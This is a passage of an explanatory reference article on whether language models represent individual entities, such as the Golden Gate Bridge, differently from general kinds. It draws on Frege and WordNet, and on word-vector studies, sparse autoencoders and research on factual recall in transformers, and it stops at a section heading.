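# How language models represent individual entities and general kinds

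## One bridge and bridges in general: the question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, and patterns in those numbers are associated with recognisable subjects. Some of these subjects are individual entities, such as Marie Curie, Mumbai or the Golden Gate Bridge. Others are kinds, which are categories that can have many members, such as scientist, city or suspension bridge. Whether a model represents individuals differently from kinds is a question for interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what neural networks do by studying what happens inside them.

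The Golden Gate Bridge is a convenient example of an individual that belongs to a general kind. It has spanned the strait between San Francisco Bay and the Pacific since 1937, and it is one of many suspension bridges, whose roadways hang from cables slung between towers. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, has an internal feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and others that respond to tourist attractions or to transport structures in general.

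Such a finding can mean two things. The features may all be the same sort of thing and differ only in how many things they cover, with the tourist attraction feature covering many and the bridge feature very few. Or a representation of one particular thing may have a structure that no representation of a kind shares. To choose between these readings, we need a clear idea of what separates an individual from a kind, and the most obvious ideas about that are wrong.

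### Membership and inclusion

Compare "the Golden Gate Bridge is a suspension bridge" with "a suspension bridge is a bridge". The grammar is nearly the same, but the relation is not. The first sentence relates a thing to a kind that it belongs to. This is membership, or instantiation. The second relates a narrower kind to a wider one, which is inclusion. Write *g* for the Golden Gate Bridge, *S* for the suspension bridges and *B* for the bridges, and the two sentences become

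$$g \in S \qquad\text{and}\qquad S \subseteq B.$$

A set *S* is included in a set *B*, written *S* ⊆ *B*, when every member of *S* is also a member of *B*. Suspension bridges are a kind of bridge, so every suspension bridge is also a bridge. The definition does not apply to the Golden Gate Bridge, which is an individual rather than a kind and has no members. Its towers and cables are parts of it, not examples of it.

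In *On Concept and Object* (1892), the German logician Gottlob Frege criticized another logician for confusing these "two fundamentally different relations". He also distinguished both from identity. "The morning star is Venus" is an equation, so its terms can be swapped, whereas "The morning star is a planet" places an object under a concept and can't be reversed.

Frege allows a concept that only Venus satisfies, that of being no other than Venus, but he holds that it is still a concept and not the planet. Similarly, "identical with the Golden Gate Bridge" defines a kind with exactly one member, which is a subkind of suspension bridge. This kind is distinct from the bridge itself, since only the bridge carries traffic. The question about language models is hard because a system might still handle an individual entirely through its one-member kind.

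WordNet, a lexical database of English, for years did not distinguish individuals from kinds. It used the same "is a" relation for "a heroine is a woman" and "Rosa Parks is a woman". Miller and Hristea set out to fix this in *WordNet Nouns* (2006). They went through 24,073 sets of synonyms by hand and agreed that 7,671 of them stood for individuals. Their criteria were that the word is a proper noun and that it refers to a unique entity. Nothing can therefore stand below it in the hierarchy, since an instance has no instances. They also suggest testing whether something can be called numerous. Women and suspension bridges can, but Rosa Parks cannot.

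### Why names and narrowness are the wrong tests

Proper nouns don't always stand for individuals, and Miller and Hristea found the exceptions common enough to make automatic sorting impossible. "Tylenol" is a capitalised trade name, but it stands for a class, since people can take two Tylenol. "Beethoven" stands for an individual when it refers to the composer and for a class when someone loves to listen to Beethoven. The two taggers disagreed about the Bible, which one counted as an individual text and the other as a class that includes the King James and the Vulgate. Frege gives a similar example, "Trieste is no Vienna", where "Vienna" means something like "metropolis". The name of a bridge can be used this way too, as when the Strömsund Bridge in Sweden is nicknamed "Jämtland's Golden Gate".

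The shortcut fails in the other direction as well. "The longest bridge in the city" contains no name of a bridge, and it picks out one bridge all the same. It does so by laying down a condition and leaving it to the world to settle which bridge meets it. Goodman and Genone, in *Mental Files and Singular Thought*, set out the contrast in logical notation with an example about Barack Obama and the 44th president. With *L* for "is a longest bridge in the city" and *C* for "is closed today", the bridge version runs

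$$\exists x\,[L(x) \wedge \forall y\,(L(y) \rightarrow y = x) \wedge C(x)] \qquad\text{against}\qquad C(g).$$

The formula on the left means that something is a longest bridge in the city, nothing else is, and it is closed. The formula on the right means that the Golden Gate Bridge is closed. The same bridge may make both true. But the formula on the left generalises over everything there is and happens to pick out one thing, which is why Goodman and Genone call such a content the limiting case of a general one. If the city builds a longer bridge, the description will pick out the new bridge, while the name will still refer to the Golden Gate Bridge.

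A singular concept is about one particular thing, while a general concept applies to whatever meets a condition, however many things do. Frege used the word "concept" only for the general kind, but later writers use it more broadly. Philosophers dispute what makes a concept singular, but this rough definition is enough for now. Heagren, in *What Makes Thoughts about Specific Things?*, argues that whole thoughts are neither singular nor general, because one thought can mix the two. For example, "someone stole my wallet" is about a particular wallet but no particular thief. The distinction applies instead to the concepts that make up a thought, and even these may have parts of the other type. "A bridge in San Francisco" is a general concept that contains a singular concept of San Francisco.

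An individual bridge differs from even a very narrow kind of bridge. "Suspension bridge" can be narrowed to "orange suspension bridge", then to "orange suspension bridge with a main span of 1,280 metres", and so on, but no amount of qualitative detail guarantees that only the Golden Gate Bridge fits. If somebody built an exact replica across another strait, every qualitative description of the original would fit the replica too. There would still be two bridges, and repainting one would leave the other orange. Adding a location would help, but "in San Francisco" brings in a second individual, and one can imagine a replica of San Francisco too.

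A kind with only one member is still a kind, not an individual. When the 1915 Çanakkale Bridge opened in Turkey in March 2022, with a main span of 2,023 metres, it became the only suspension bridge with a main span above two kilometres. Any suspension bridge built later with a main span above two kilometres would belong to the same kind, whereas the Golden Gate Bridge is an individual and can't gain members.

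So a representation that amounted to a very detailed description would respond to the bridge and its replica in the same way, however rarely it became active in practice. Such a representation is hard to distinguish from a singular one when testing a language model, because exact replicas of famous things hardly ever appear in text, and the two will respond to almost all the same sentences.

### What happens inside a transformer

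Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Golden Gate Bridge" is typically three tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares the residual stream to an addressable memory that the model's components read from and write to.

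The components come in layers, and each layer does two things. Attention copies information between positions. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Both add their results to the stream without replacing what is there. With *h* for the stream after a given layer, and leaving out a rescaling step, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, writes a layer as

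$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

At any layer, the stream is the original token vector plus everything the components have added since. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

When a model reads "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in", it cannot represent the bridge as such at the position of "Golden", because it cannot attend to the later words and the text could have continued with "retriever". *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes that attention reaches only the same position and earlier ones. The model can therefore combine all three words only once it reaches "Bridge". It has to assemble any representation of the individual bridge, which has no entry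 in its vocabulary.

An MLP consists of many neurons, and each neuron is a simple device. It compares the stream with a fixed pattern *w*, passes the result through a nonlinear function σ to get its activation *a*, and adds a fixed vector *v* to the stream in proportion:

$$a = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad h \leftarrow h + a\,v.$$

Most recent models use a slightly more complicated rule to compute *a*, but *Weight Patching* (2026) gives the same form for what such a neuron writes, which is its activation times one fixed vector. In principle, a neuron could respond only to the Golden Gate Bridge and write a vector that makes "1937" and "San Francisco" more likely later on.

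### Directions and superposition

Most neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. This is one reason interpretability research has moved from neurons to directions. A direction is a vector φ in the same space as the stream. The product φ · *h* measures how far the stream points in that direction, and adding a positive multiple of φ makes it point further that way. According to the linear representation hypothesis, meaningful properties correspond to directions, so a state of the stream is roughly a weighted sum of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats this as a useful approximation with known counterexamples, which seems right.

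This report refers to directions in the residual stream and neurons in the MLP. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains the reason for this distinction. One could rotate a space like the residual stream, undo the rotation in the weights that come after it, and get an identical model with different coordinates, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special status. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which makes features more likely to line up with single neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

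A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. The superposition hypothesis is that models use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

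Features arranged this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also produces a value of cos 72°, or about 0.31, for each of its neighbours. It produces negative values for the two far corners, which a network can discard by setting them to zero. The arrangement is useful when features are rare, because two of them then seldom occur together and interfere.

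Individual entities are rare in this sense. Very few tokens in a large body of text have anything to do with the Golden Gate Bridge, and a large model can give some information about far more people, places and works than there are dimensions in its stream, which has only a few thousand. If superposition happens in real models, we would expect a lot of it among entities. Whether it does is still uncertain. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites work in which polysemantic neurons arose without any shortage of space.

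### Sparse autoencoders

If the stream is a sum of many overlapping directions, one would like to recover the terms of the sum. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, smaller network that researchers train for this purpose on the activations of the first. It has an encoding step and a decoding step. For an activation *x*, such as the state of the residual stream at one position in one layer, the encoder computes a strength for each of *F* features:

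$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

Here *e*ᵢ is a vector that the SAE has learned, *b*ᵢ is a learned number, and ReLU leaves positive values alone and turns negative ones into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from a constant vector *c* and one learned direction *d*ᵢ for each feature:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Training makes the following quantity small, on average over a large collection of activations:

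$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert.$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once, with λ setting the weight of the second penalty. Each strength is multiplied by the length of *d*ᵢ because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, so the dictionary may leave out a fair amount.

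To take invented numbers, an SAE might rewrite the stream at the last word of "Golden Gate Bridge" as 8 times a Golden Gate Bridge direction, plus 3 times a tourist-attraction direction, plus 2 times a San Francisco direction, plus a remainder. Every feature gets one encoding vector, one number and one decoding direction, whether it responds to a single bridge or to infrastructure in general. Because an SAE gives individuals and kinds the same form by construction, finding features for both is no evidence that the model itself treats them alike. Evidence on that question has to come from when the features are active, how they relate to one another, and what they do.

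### Probes and steering

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether the text is about a suspension bridge. If the probe succeeds on new text, the activations contain that information in a form the probe can extract, but this does not show that the model uses it.

For use, one has to intervene. In steering, a researcher changes an activation along a chosen direction while the model is running and observes the output. With an SAE, setting feature *i* to a chosen value *k* and leaving everything else as it was amounts to

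$$x \leftarrow x + (k - f_i(x))\,d_i.$$

If raising a bridge feature's activation makes the model mention the bridge in answers about something else, then the direction influences behaviour in a way that fits its label. This is better evidence than a probe gives, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a direction that steers a model towards a concept need not be the only place, or even the main one, where the model represents it.

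### Five ways to differ in structure

"Structure" is a loose word, and two representations may be alike in one respect and unlike in another. The following list of five respects is this reference's own.

One possible difference between individuals and kinds is the layer at which their representations appear. In "Golden Gate Bridge", the last token is enough to suggest a bridge, and this may already be in the token's starting vector. Which bridge it is can emerge only after attention has brought in information from the two earlier words. But this difference in layer could come from the length of the name, since a kind such as "suspension bridge" also takes more than one token, and an individual such as "Mumbai" may take only one. A fair comparison has to match individuals and kinds for name length.

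Representations may also differ in form. A model might devote a single neuron to the Golden Gate Bridge and represent suspension bridges by a direction that runs across thousands of neurons. Or it might have nothing specific to the Golden Gate Bridge and represent it by a distributed pattern in which "suspension bridge", "San Francisco" and "orange" are active together. One should not expect a single neuron by default. When Templeton and colleagues compared a sample of their features with the neurons in all earlier layers, 82 percent of the features had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3.

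Another test is whether a representation is stable when the same thing goes by different names. "The Golden Gate Bridge", its Chinese name 金門大橋 and "the big orange bridge north of San Francisco" share hardly any tokens, but if the model has a representation of the bridge itself, it should be active for all three. The test also applies to kinds, since "suspension bridge" has translations and paraphrases too. But a paraphrase of a kind has to preserve the condition for belonging to it, whereas two descriptions of one bridge may have nothing in common except the bridge they refer to.

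Separation is the reverse demand, that a model should represent different things differently even when they share a name or an appearance. Strictly speaking, the Golden Gate is the strait and not the bridge, and Jämtland's Golden Gate is a different thing from both. Miller and Hristea faced the same problem with Bethlehem in the Holy Land and Bethlehem in Pennsylvania, and tagged them as two instances. A good representation of the Golden Gate Bridge responds to the bridge but not to an exact replica, whereas a good representation of suspension bridges responds in the same way to both, because both are suspension bridges.

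The last respect to compare is what changes when someone edits the representation. Suppose a researcher edits a model so that it describes suspension bridges as hanging from chains. If the model connects members to their kind, its answers about the Golden Gate Bridge should change too. But an edit that makes the model describe the Golden Gate Bridge as green should not change the colour it gives for other suspension bridges. One would hope to see this asymmetry, but it cannot by itself distinguish an individual from a very narrow kind, since edits to "bridge" should also affect "suspension bridge" and not the other way round. That would take an edit whose effects differ between the two, such as one that leads the model to write about several Golden Gate Bridges as readily as it writes about several suspension bridges.

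## 2015 to 2021: names and common nouns in word vectors

Word vectors, which are older and simpler than transformers, gave researchers an early way to compare individuals with kinds. Each word has one static vector, which is the same in every sentence. No layers add information to it, so any difference between individuals and kinds must be in the positions of their vectors.

### How a word gets its vector

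Static vectors rest on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that the contexts in which an expression appears provide information about its meaning (Emerson, 2020, *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*). "Chemist" and "physicist" both appear near "laboratory" and "professor", so a program that processes only text can place the two words close together.

The simplest method counts how often each word appears near each other word. Skip-gram, a method in the Word2Vec program of 2013, uses prediction instead. It gives every word *w* a vector *v*, random at first, and a second vector *u* for its role as a neighbour of other words. It then goes through a large body of text and predicts, from each word, the words within a few places of it:

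$$p(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp(u_c \cdot v_w)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(u_{c'} \cdot v_w)}.$$

Whenever *c* does occur near *w*, training adjusts the vectors to make this probability a little higher. (In practice the program avoids the long sum by comparing real neighbours with a few random words.) Two words with similar neighbours need similar vectors to predict them, so they end up pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity,

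$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert y \rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

The procedure does not distinguish words for individuals from words for kinds. "Mumbai" and "city" are both entries in the same vocabulary, so if names and common nouns end up in different parts of the vector space, the difference must come from the words that surround them in the text.

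### Why names came late

Most early research on word vectors dealt with common nouns, not names. One reason is that vectors are better at capturing degrees of similarity than specific facts. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, observe that vectors easily capture that Italy is more similar to Spain than to Germany, while the specific attributes a database would list for Italy are difficult to extract. They argue that vectors do nevertheless encode such attributes. Boleda, Gupta and Padó (2017), in *Instances and Concepts in Distributional Space*, note that similarity can mislead, since "white man" and "black man" have very similar vectors but being one does not entail being the other.

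Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2018) point out in *Instantiation* that formal semantics treats category membership as given. It postulates that Jane Goodall belongs to the set of scientists without explaining what makes her one. Builders of knowledge bases collected facts about millions of entities but paid little attention to how people use those entities' names. Word vectors for names are also hard to test. Researchers usually check word vectors against human judgments of similarity, but Bruera and Herbelot (2021) note in *Novel Aficionados and Doppelgängers* that annotators may not know who a name refers to.

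### Where the vectors lie

To study membership directly, Gupta and colleagues collected pairs such as Mumbai and city from WordNet, which by then marked individuals separately from kinds. They kept the pairs whose names and nouns both had vectors in a set trained with skip-gram on about 100 billion words of Google News. This left 5,469 pairs, with 4,750 entities and 577 categories. There are more pairs than entities because some entities belong to more than one category. George Washington, for example, was both a president and a general. About four fifths of the entities are people or places. The vectors have 1,000 dimensions, and a two-word name like "George Washington" has a single vector.

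When Gupta and colleagues sorted the vectors into a few clusters by similarity, the main division was between people and inanimate things rather than between individuals and kinds. Category nouns formed their own cluster only when they used more clusters, and even that cluster, mostly words for professions and social roles, contained many individuals.

More surprisingly, an entity's vector is typically closer to that of another member of its category than to that of the category noun, as if Marie Curie's were closer to Einstein's than to the vector for "scientist". Two entities of the same category have a mean cosine similarity of 0.22, while an entity and its category noun have a mean of 0.16. Both figures are well above those for arbitrary pairs, which are 0.05 and 0.04 respectively, so the noun is related to its members, but it usually lies outside the region they occupy. In a two-dimensional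 plot of patriarchs and geneticists, each category's noun was even closer to the other category's members than to its own.

These are averages, with standard deviations of around 0.1, so there must be many exceptions. Still, the vector for "scientist" is not in the middle of the vectors for individual scientists.

### Telling a name from a noun is easy

Gupta and colleagues then trained classifiers to decide, from two vectors, whether the first represented an instance of the kind represented by the second. They made four types of incorrect pair and tested each type against an equal number of correct pairs.

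A classifier can do well on such a test by memorising words. If "city" is a good answer in hundreds of training pairs, the classifier can learn to accept "city" without learning anything about cities. Gupta and colleagues therefore split the test pairs into 83 groups and, for each group, removed every training pair that shared a word with it. On the hardest of the four tests, this lowered the score of a network with two hidden layers from 0.83 to 0.69.

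The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision *P*, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall *R*, the share of correct pairs that get a "yes":

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Always answering yes gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and so an F1 of 0.67.

| Wrong pair | Example | Always yes | Linear classifier | Network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pair reversed | city – Mumbai | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
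| Another entity of the same broad class | Mumbai – Vicksburg | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Wrong category from any class | Mumbai – statesman | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Wrong category from the same class | Mumbai – residential area | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The 0.96 in the first row doesn't show that the classifier learned membership, because it can reject "city – Mumbai" without relating the two words. It only has to detect that the first vector belongs to a noun and not to a name. Boleda and colleagues had shown this in their pilot study, where a classifier that received only the first vector of each pair scored 0.96 on reversed pairs, and a simple rule about capital letters scored 1.00. The second row has the same weakness, since "Mumbai – Vicksburg" can be rejected because its second word is a name.

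Only the last two rows test instantiation itself, and there the linear classifier does worse than always answering yes. A little algebra explains why it has to struggle. A linear classifier scores a pair by adding a number for the entity *e* to a number for the category *c*:

$$s(e, c) = \alpha \cdot e + \beta \cdot c + k.$$

So for any two entities and any two categories,

$$s(\text{Washington}, \text{general}) + s(\text{Mumbai}, \text{city}) = s(\text{Washington}, \text{city}) + s(\text{Mumbai}, \text{general}).$$

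No threshold can accept both pairs on the left and reject both pairs on the right. Such a classifier can score entities and categories separately, but it can't detect whether an entity and a category match.

A network with a hidden layer can, and it scored 0.85 when the wrong category came from anywhere. In that test, it often helps to match people with words for people and places with words for places. When the wrong category came from the same class, the network scored 0.70. That is only 3 points above the score for always answering yes, but the comparison slightly understates the network's ability, because a classifier that had learned to judge 70 percent of the correct pairs and 70 percent of the wrong pairs accurately would also score 0.70.

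The network's mistakes were mostly to assign individuals to kinds they were only associated with. A two-layer version classed the Cheshire Cat as a writer, presumably because the name comes up often in discussions of literature, and the novelist Edna Ferber as a composer. A few of the supposed mistakes were correct answers missing from WordNet. For example, the network called Yalta a port, which it is, but WordNet lists it only as a city. Overall, the vectors contain some information about which kinds an individual belongs to, but it is hard to separate from information about what the individual is associated with.

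### Membership compared with inclusion

If these vectors represented an individual as a very narrow kind, telling Mozart from "composer" should be about as hard as telling "chemist" from "scientist". Boleda and colleagues tested linear classifiers on both relations and found membership (Mozart is a composer) much easier than inclusion (chemists are scientists). When the wrong pairs were correct pairs reversed, the best score was 0.99 for membership and 0.78 for inclusion. When all types of wrong pair were mixed together, the best scores were 0.79 and 0.31.

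The second comparison is weaker than it looks, because the pilot study kept entities from appearing in both training and test data but let the category nouns recur. On its hardest membership test, where the wrong pair is something like "Mozart – garden", a linear classifier had the best score, 0.79. The algebra above shows that it could not have achieved this by matching composers with "composer", but it could learn which nouns tend to be right answers. It had more opportunity to do so in the membership data, which had about 13 correct pairs for each category noun, than in the inclusion data, which had about 3 for each wider kind. When Gupta and colleagues later prevented it from relying on this, the linear classifier's score fell to 0.55.

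The result for reversed pairs is more reliable, since a linear classifier still scored 0.96 on them when it couldn't use that route. It supports the idea that word vectors encode the relation between a kind and an individual differently from the relation between a broader kind and a narrower one. It doesn't show whether the difference has to do with individuals or only with names.

### A category as the average of its members

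Since the noun's vector lies outside the region of its members' vectors, Gupta and colleagues tried representing a category by its centroid instead, which is the average of the members' vectors.

To take an invented example in two dimensions, suppose that Curie is at (2, 5), Einstein at (5, 2) and Mendel at (5, 5). Their centroid is

$$\left(\frac{2 + 5 + 5}{3},\; \frac{5 + 2 + 5}{3}\right) = (4, 4).$$

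Suppose the noun "scientist" is at (5, 0), and two new entities, Noether and Mumbai, are at (3, 4) and (4, −3). The noun's cosine similarity is 15/25, or 0.6, with Noether and 20/25, or 0.8, with Mumbai, so ranking entities by their similarity to the noun wrongly places Mumbai above Noether as a scientist. Using the centroid instead gives Noether 0.99 and Mumbai 0.14.

With real vectors the centroid has a further advantage, because averaging cancels what is peculiar to each member. Take ten vectors of equal length with a mean similarity of 0.22 to one another. A new vector that has a similarity of 0.22 to each of the ten has a similarity of

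$$0.22 \times \sqrt{\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.22}} \approx 0.40$$

to their average. A noun at 0.16 from each member rises to 0.29 in the same way. Gupta and colleagues found a mean similarity of exactly 0.29 between nouns and centroids, and took the rise from 0.16 as a sign that centroids make good category representations. But since their data have between nine and ten pairs per category, averaging would produce about that figure anyway.

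Their second experiment gives better evidence. They kept the 159 categories with at least five entities, trained the same networks again, and left each test entity out of the centroids. With centroids in place of nouns, the score of the network with one hidden layer rose from 0.85 to 0.90 when the wrong category came from any class, and from 0.71 to 0.79 when it came from the same class. With all the wrong pairs mixed and the harder categories included, the best score rose from 0.65 to 0.76. On reversed pairs it stayed at 0.98, because a classifier only has to tell names from nouns on those pairs.

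Westera, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional models of category concepts based on names of category members*, extended the idea and found that averaged name vectors also predict how related people judge two categories to be better than noun vectors do. The improvement was largest for ambiguous nouns. This makes sense because an ambiguous noun's vector mixes its meanings, whereas the names of a category's members belong to only one.

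The centroid method works just as well when a category's members are kinds as when they are individuals, so its success doesn't show that centroids capture something special about individuals. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024) applied the method to the internal representations of large language models, using 1,112 common-noun concepts in 18 categories such as animal, tool and vehicle, and assigned about 90 percent of the concepts to the right category. Centroids also can't distinguish an individual from a category that contains only that individual, because the average of a single vector is that vector. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge and the kind "identical with the Golden Gate Bridge" have the same representation.

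### Finding the same character twice

A representation of an individual should also be recognisable from one text to another and distinct from representations of other individuals. Bruera and Herbelot designed a test of both properties using 59 novels from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. They gave each character one label, so that "Mr. Darcy", "Darcy Fitzwilliam" and "Darcy" all counted as mentions of the same man. They then cut each novel in half and made one vector for each character from each half.

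The task is to match each character's vector from the first half of a novel with the same character's vector from the second half. For Darcy, this means ranking all the characters' second-half vectors by cosine similarity to his first-half vector. The score is perfect if his own second-half vector ranks first. Bruera and Herbelot then repeated the test with the most frequent common nouns in each novel, using as many nouns as there were characters.

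They tried six models: one based on counts, two based on Word2Vec, and three that use context (ELMo and two sizes of BERT, a transformer from 2018). All six did worse on the names than on common nouns. For common nouns, the matching vector most often ranked first, but for characters it was often lower. The more characters a novel had, the worse the models did with them. The pattern of similarities among characters also differed more between the two halves than the pattern among nouns did.

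This could mean that text provides less information about individuals than about kinds, but the comparison doesn't control for how similar the words' referents are. The characters in a novel are all people, and they talk and travel together in the same scenes, while the most frequent nouns are likely to refer to much more varied things. A door and a letter are easier to tell apart than two sisters, but not because doors and letters are kinds and the sisters are individuals. A fairer test would compare the characters with nouns that resemble each other as closely, such as words for relatives or servants.

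Bruera and Herbelot also tried matching characters in the novels with the same characters on their Wikipedia pages. The models that use context again did worse on names. The Word2Vec models did badly on both names and nouns, and the count-based model did better on names, which the researchers call puzzling. So the difference between names and nouns does not hold equally well across texts and methods.

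### Use or reference?

Gupta and colleagues use names for all their individuals and common nouns for all their categories. As they point out, the gap between individuals and categories may therefore reflect how people use the two sorts of word rather than what the words stand for. This is probably the most serious objection to their interpretation.

This is plausible, because common nouns take "a", "many" and plural endings, and English names mostly do not. Bruera and Herbelot also counted the parts of speech around each mention in the novels they studied, and found more nouns and verbs near names than near common nouns. A method that learns from neighbouring words will pick up such regularities whether or not it captures anything about reference. *Source codes in human communication* (2019) goes further and argues that English grammar separates names of people from names of places, and that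 this is why the two can be distinguished by their word vectors.

Usage can also explain why the noun's vector lies outside those of its members, because people choose how general a word to use. A reporter who knows that Marie Curie won the prize will seldom write that a scientist won it, so "scientist" doesn't simply appear in all the contexts where scientists' names do. The same happens between kinds. Emerson gives the example of "mane", which occurs near "lion" but is unlikely to occur near "animal", although every lion is an animal. The general explanation in *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment* (2019) is that these vectors model the word "cat", and being the word "cat" does not entail being the word "animal".

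The two explanations overlap. Names seldom follow "many" because a name normally stands for one thing, so the difference in use results partly from the difference in reference. Separating the explanations would require expressions that resemble names in use but not in reference, or the reverse. "Tylenol" looks like a name but stands for a class of tablets, and "my neighbour" contains no name but picks out a person. If the vector for "Tylenol" lies with the names, usage explains its position, but if it lies with the common nouns, reference has a separate effect. Gupta and colleagues excluded descriptions like "my neighbour", and Bruera and Herbelot compared only names of people with common nouns, so their results can't settle the question. Usage is enough to explain the reversed pairs, and it is the simpler explanation.

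### What one vector per word leaves out

A static model gives each string of letters one vector, even when the string names several things. The vector for "Washington" mixes the contexts of the man, the state and the city. Boleda and colleagues found that their classifier had paired Einstein with "river", apparently partly because Albert Einstein's son Hans was an expert on sediment. A model that uses context can in principle represent each Washington differently in each sentence, so the mixing in static vectors is not evidence that such a model also mixes them.

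The Google News set has a single entry for "George Washington", so static vectors also have no counterpart to what a transformer builds when it combines the tokens of a longer name.

The BERT results in the novels study go only somewhat beyond static vectors. Bruera and Herbelot hid each mention of a character from BERT, took the vector it produced for the gap, and averaged these vectors over all the mentions in half a novel. This measures how well the surrounding sentences identify a character, but not what the model does when it processes the name itself.

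## 2022 to 2026: how a transformer builds a representation of one named thing

In 2022 and 2023, researchers worked out the main steps a transformer takes to get from the tokens of a name to facts about the thing named. They did this by studying how models complete short factual sentences, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

The Space Needle is an observation tower in Seattle. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.923 to "Seattle" when completing this sentence. The model receives the tower's name as four tokens, "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". None of them stands for a tower or for Seattle, and "le" is only a fragment of a word.

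### From "Space Needle" to "Seattle"

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses causal tracing to find where a model recalls such a fact. The researcher first runs the model normally and records its internal states, then runs it again with random noise added to the vectors for the name. In the example, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" to 0.001. A third run keeps the noise but restores the recorded states at one position, over a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those states carried the information that the noise had destroyed. Meng and colleagues traced facts mainly to MLP layers around the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name ("le" in the example).

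However, the model has to produce the answer at the end of the sentence, after "of". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the information gets there. They used about 1,200 sentences that GPT-2 completed correctly and about as many that GPT-J, a larger model, completed correctly. Their account has three steps, described here for the Space Needle. In the early layers, attention brings information from the rest of the name to "le", and MLP layers add attributes of the tower there. The words "is in the city of" then shape the state at "of" to specify which attribute the sentence needs. Finally, attention heads in the later layers carry that attribute from "le" to "of".

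The evidence for this order comes from cutting connections. The weight that position *r* gives to an earlier position *c* in an attention head is

$$A_{rc} = \frac{\exp(s_{rc} + M_{rc})}{\sum_{c'} \exp(s_{rc'} + M_{rc'})},$$

where *s* is a score that the head computes and *M* is normally zero for earlier positions. Setting *M* to minus infinity makes the weight zero, so nothing passes from *c* to *r* in that layer. When Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the name in this way, over several middle-to-upper layers at a time, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and this worked best in earlier layers.

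Researchers examined the model's internal state at the last token of a name by converting it into scores for the whole vocabulary, as a model does after its last layer, and looking at the top 50 tokens. For the quarterback Joe Montana, these included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, after common words were removed, close to half of the top tokens also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In GPT-2, the share was only 4 percent for the average of the name's original token vectors. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced the share in the finished state by about 88 percent, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30 percent.

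This measure counts associations as well as facts. GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". So the MLP layers seem to add a lot of information about the individual's region or profession rather than the individual.

The last step has to pick out the right answer, which does not stand out in the name's state. When an attention layer's output had the answer as its top token, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the name's state. An attention layer produced the answer this way in 68 percent of the sentences, so the account covers many cases of recall but not all.

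The process also varies between models and is hard to locate in particular layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers are important in GPT-type models but finds that facts are more concentrated in attention in models based on Qwen. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) switched off single attention or MLP blocks and found that none after the first layer made much difference to the state at the end of a name. This is consistent with the large effect of switching off ten layers if each layer adds only a little, but it means that the representation of the Space Needle is not completed at any one layer.

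### One thing under several names

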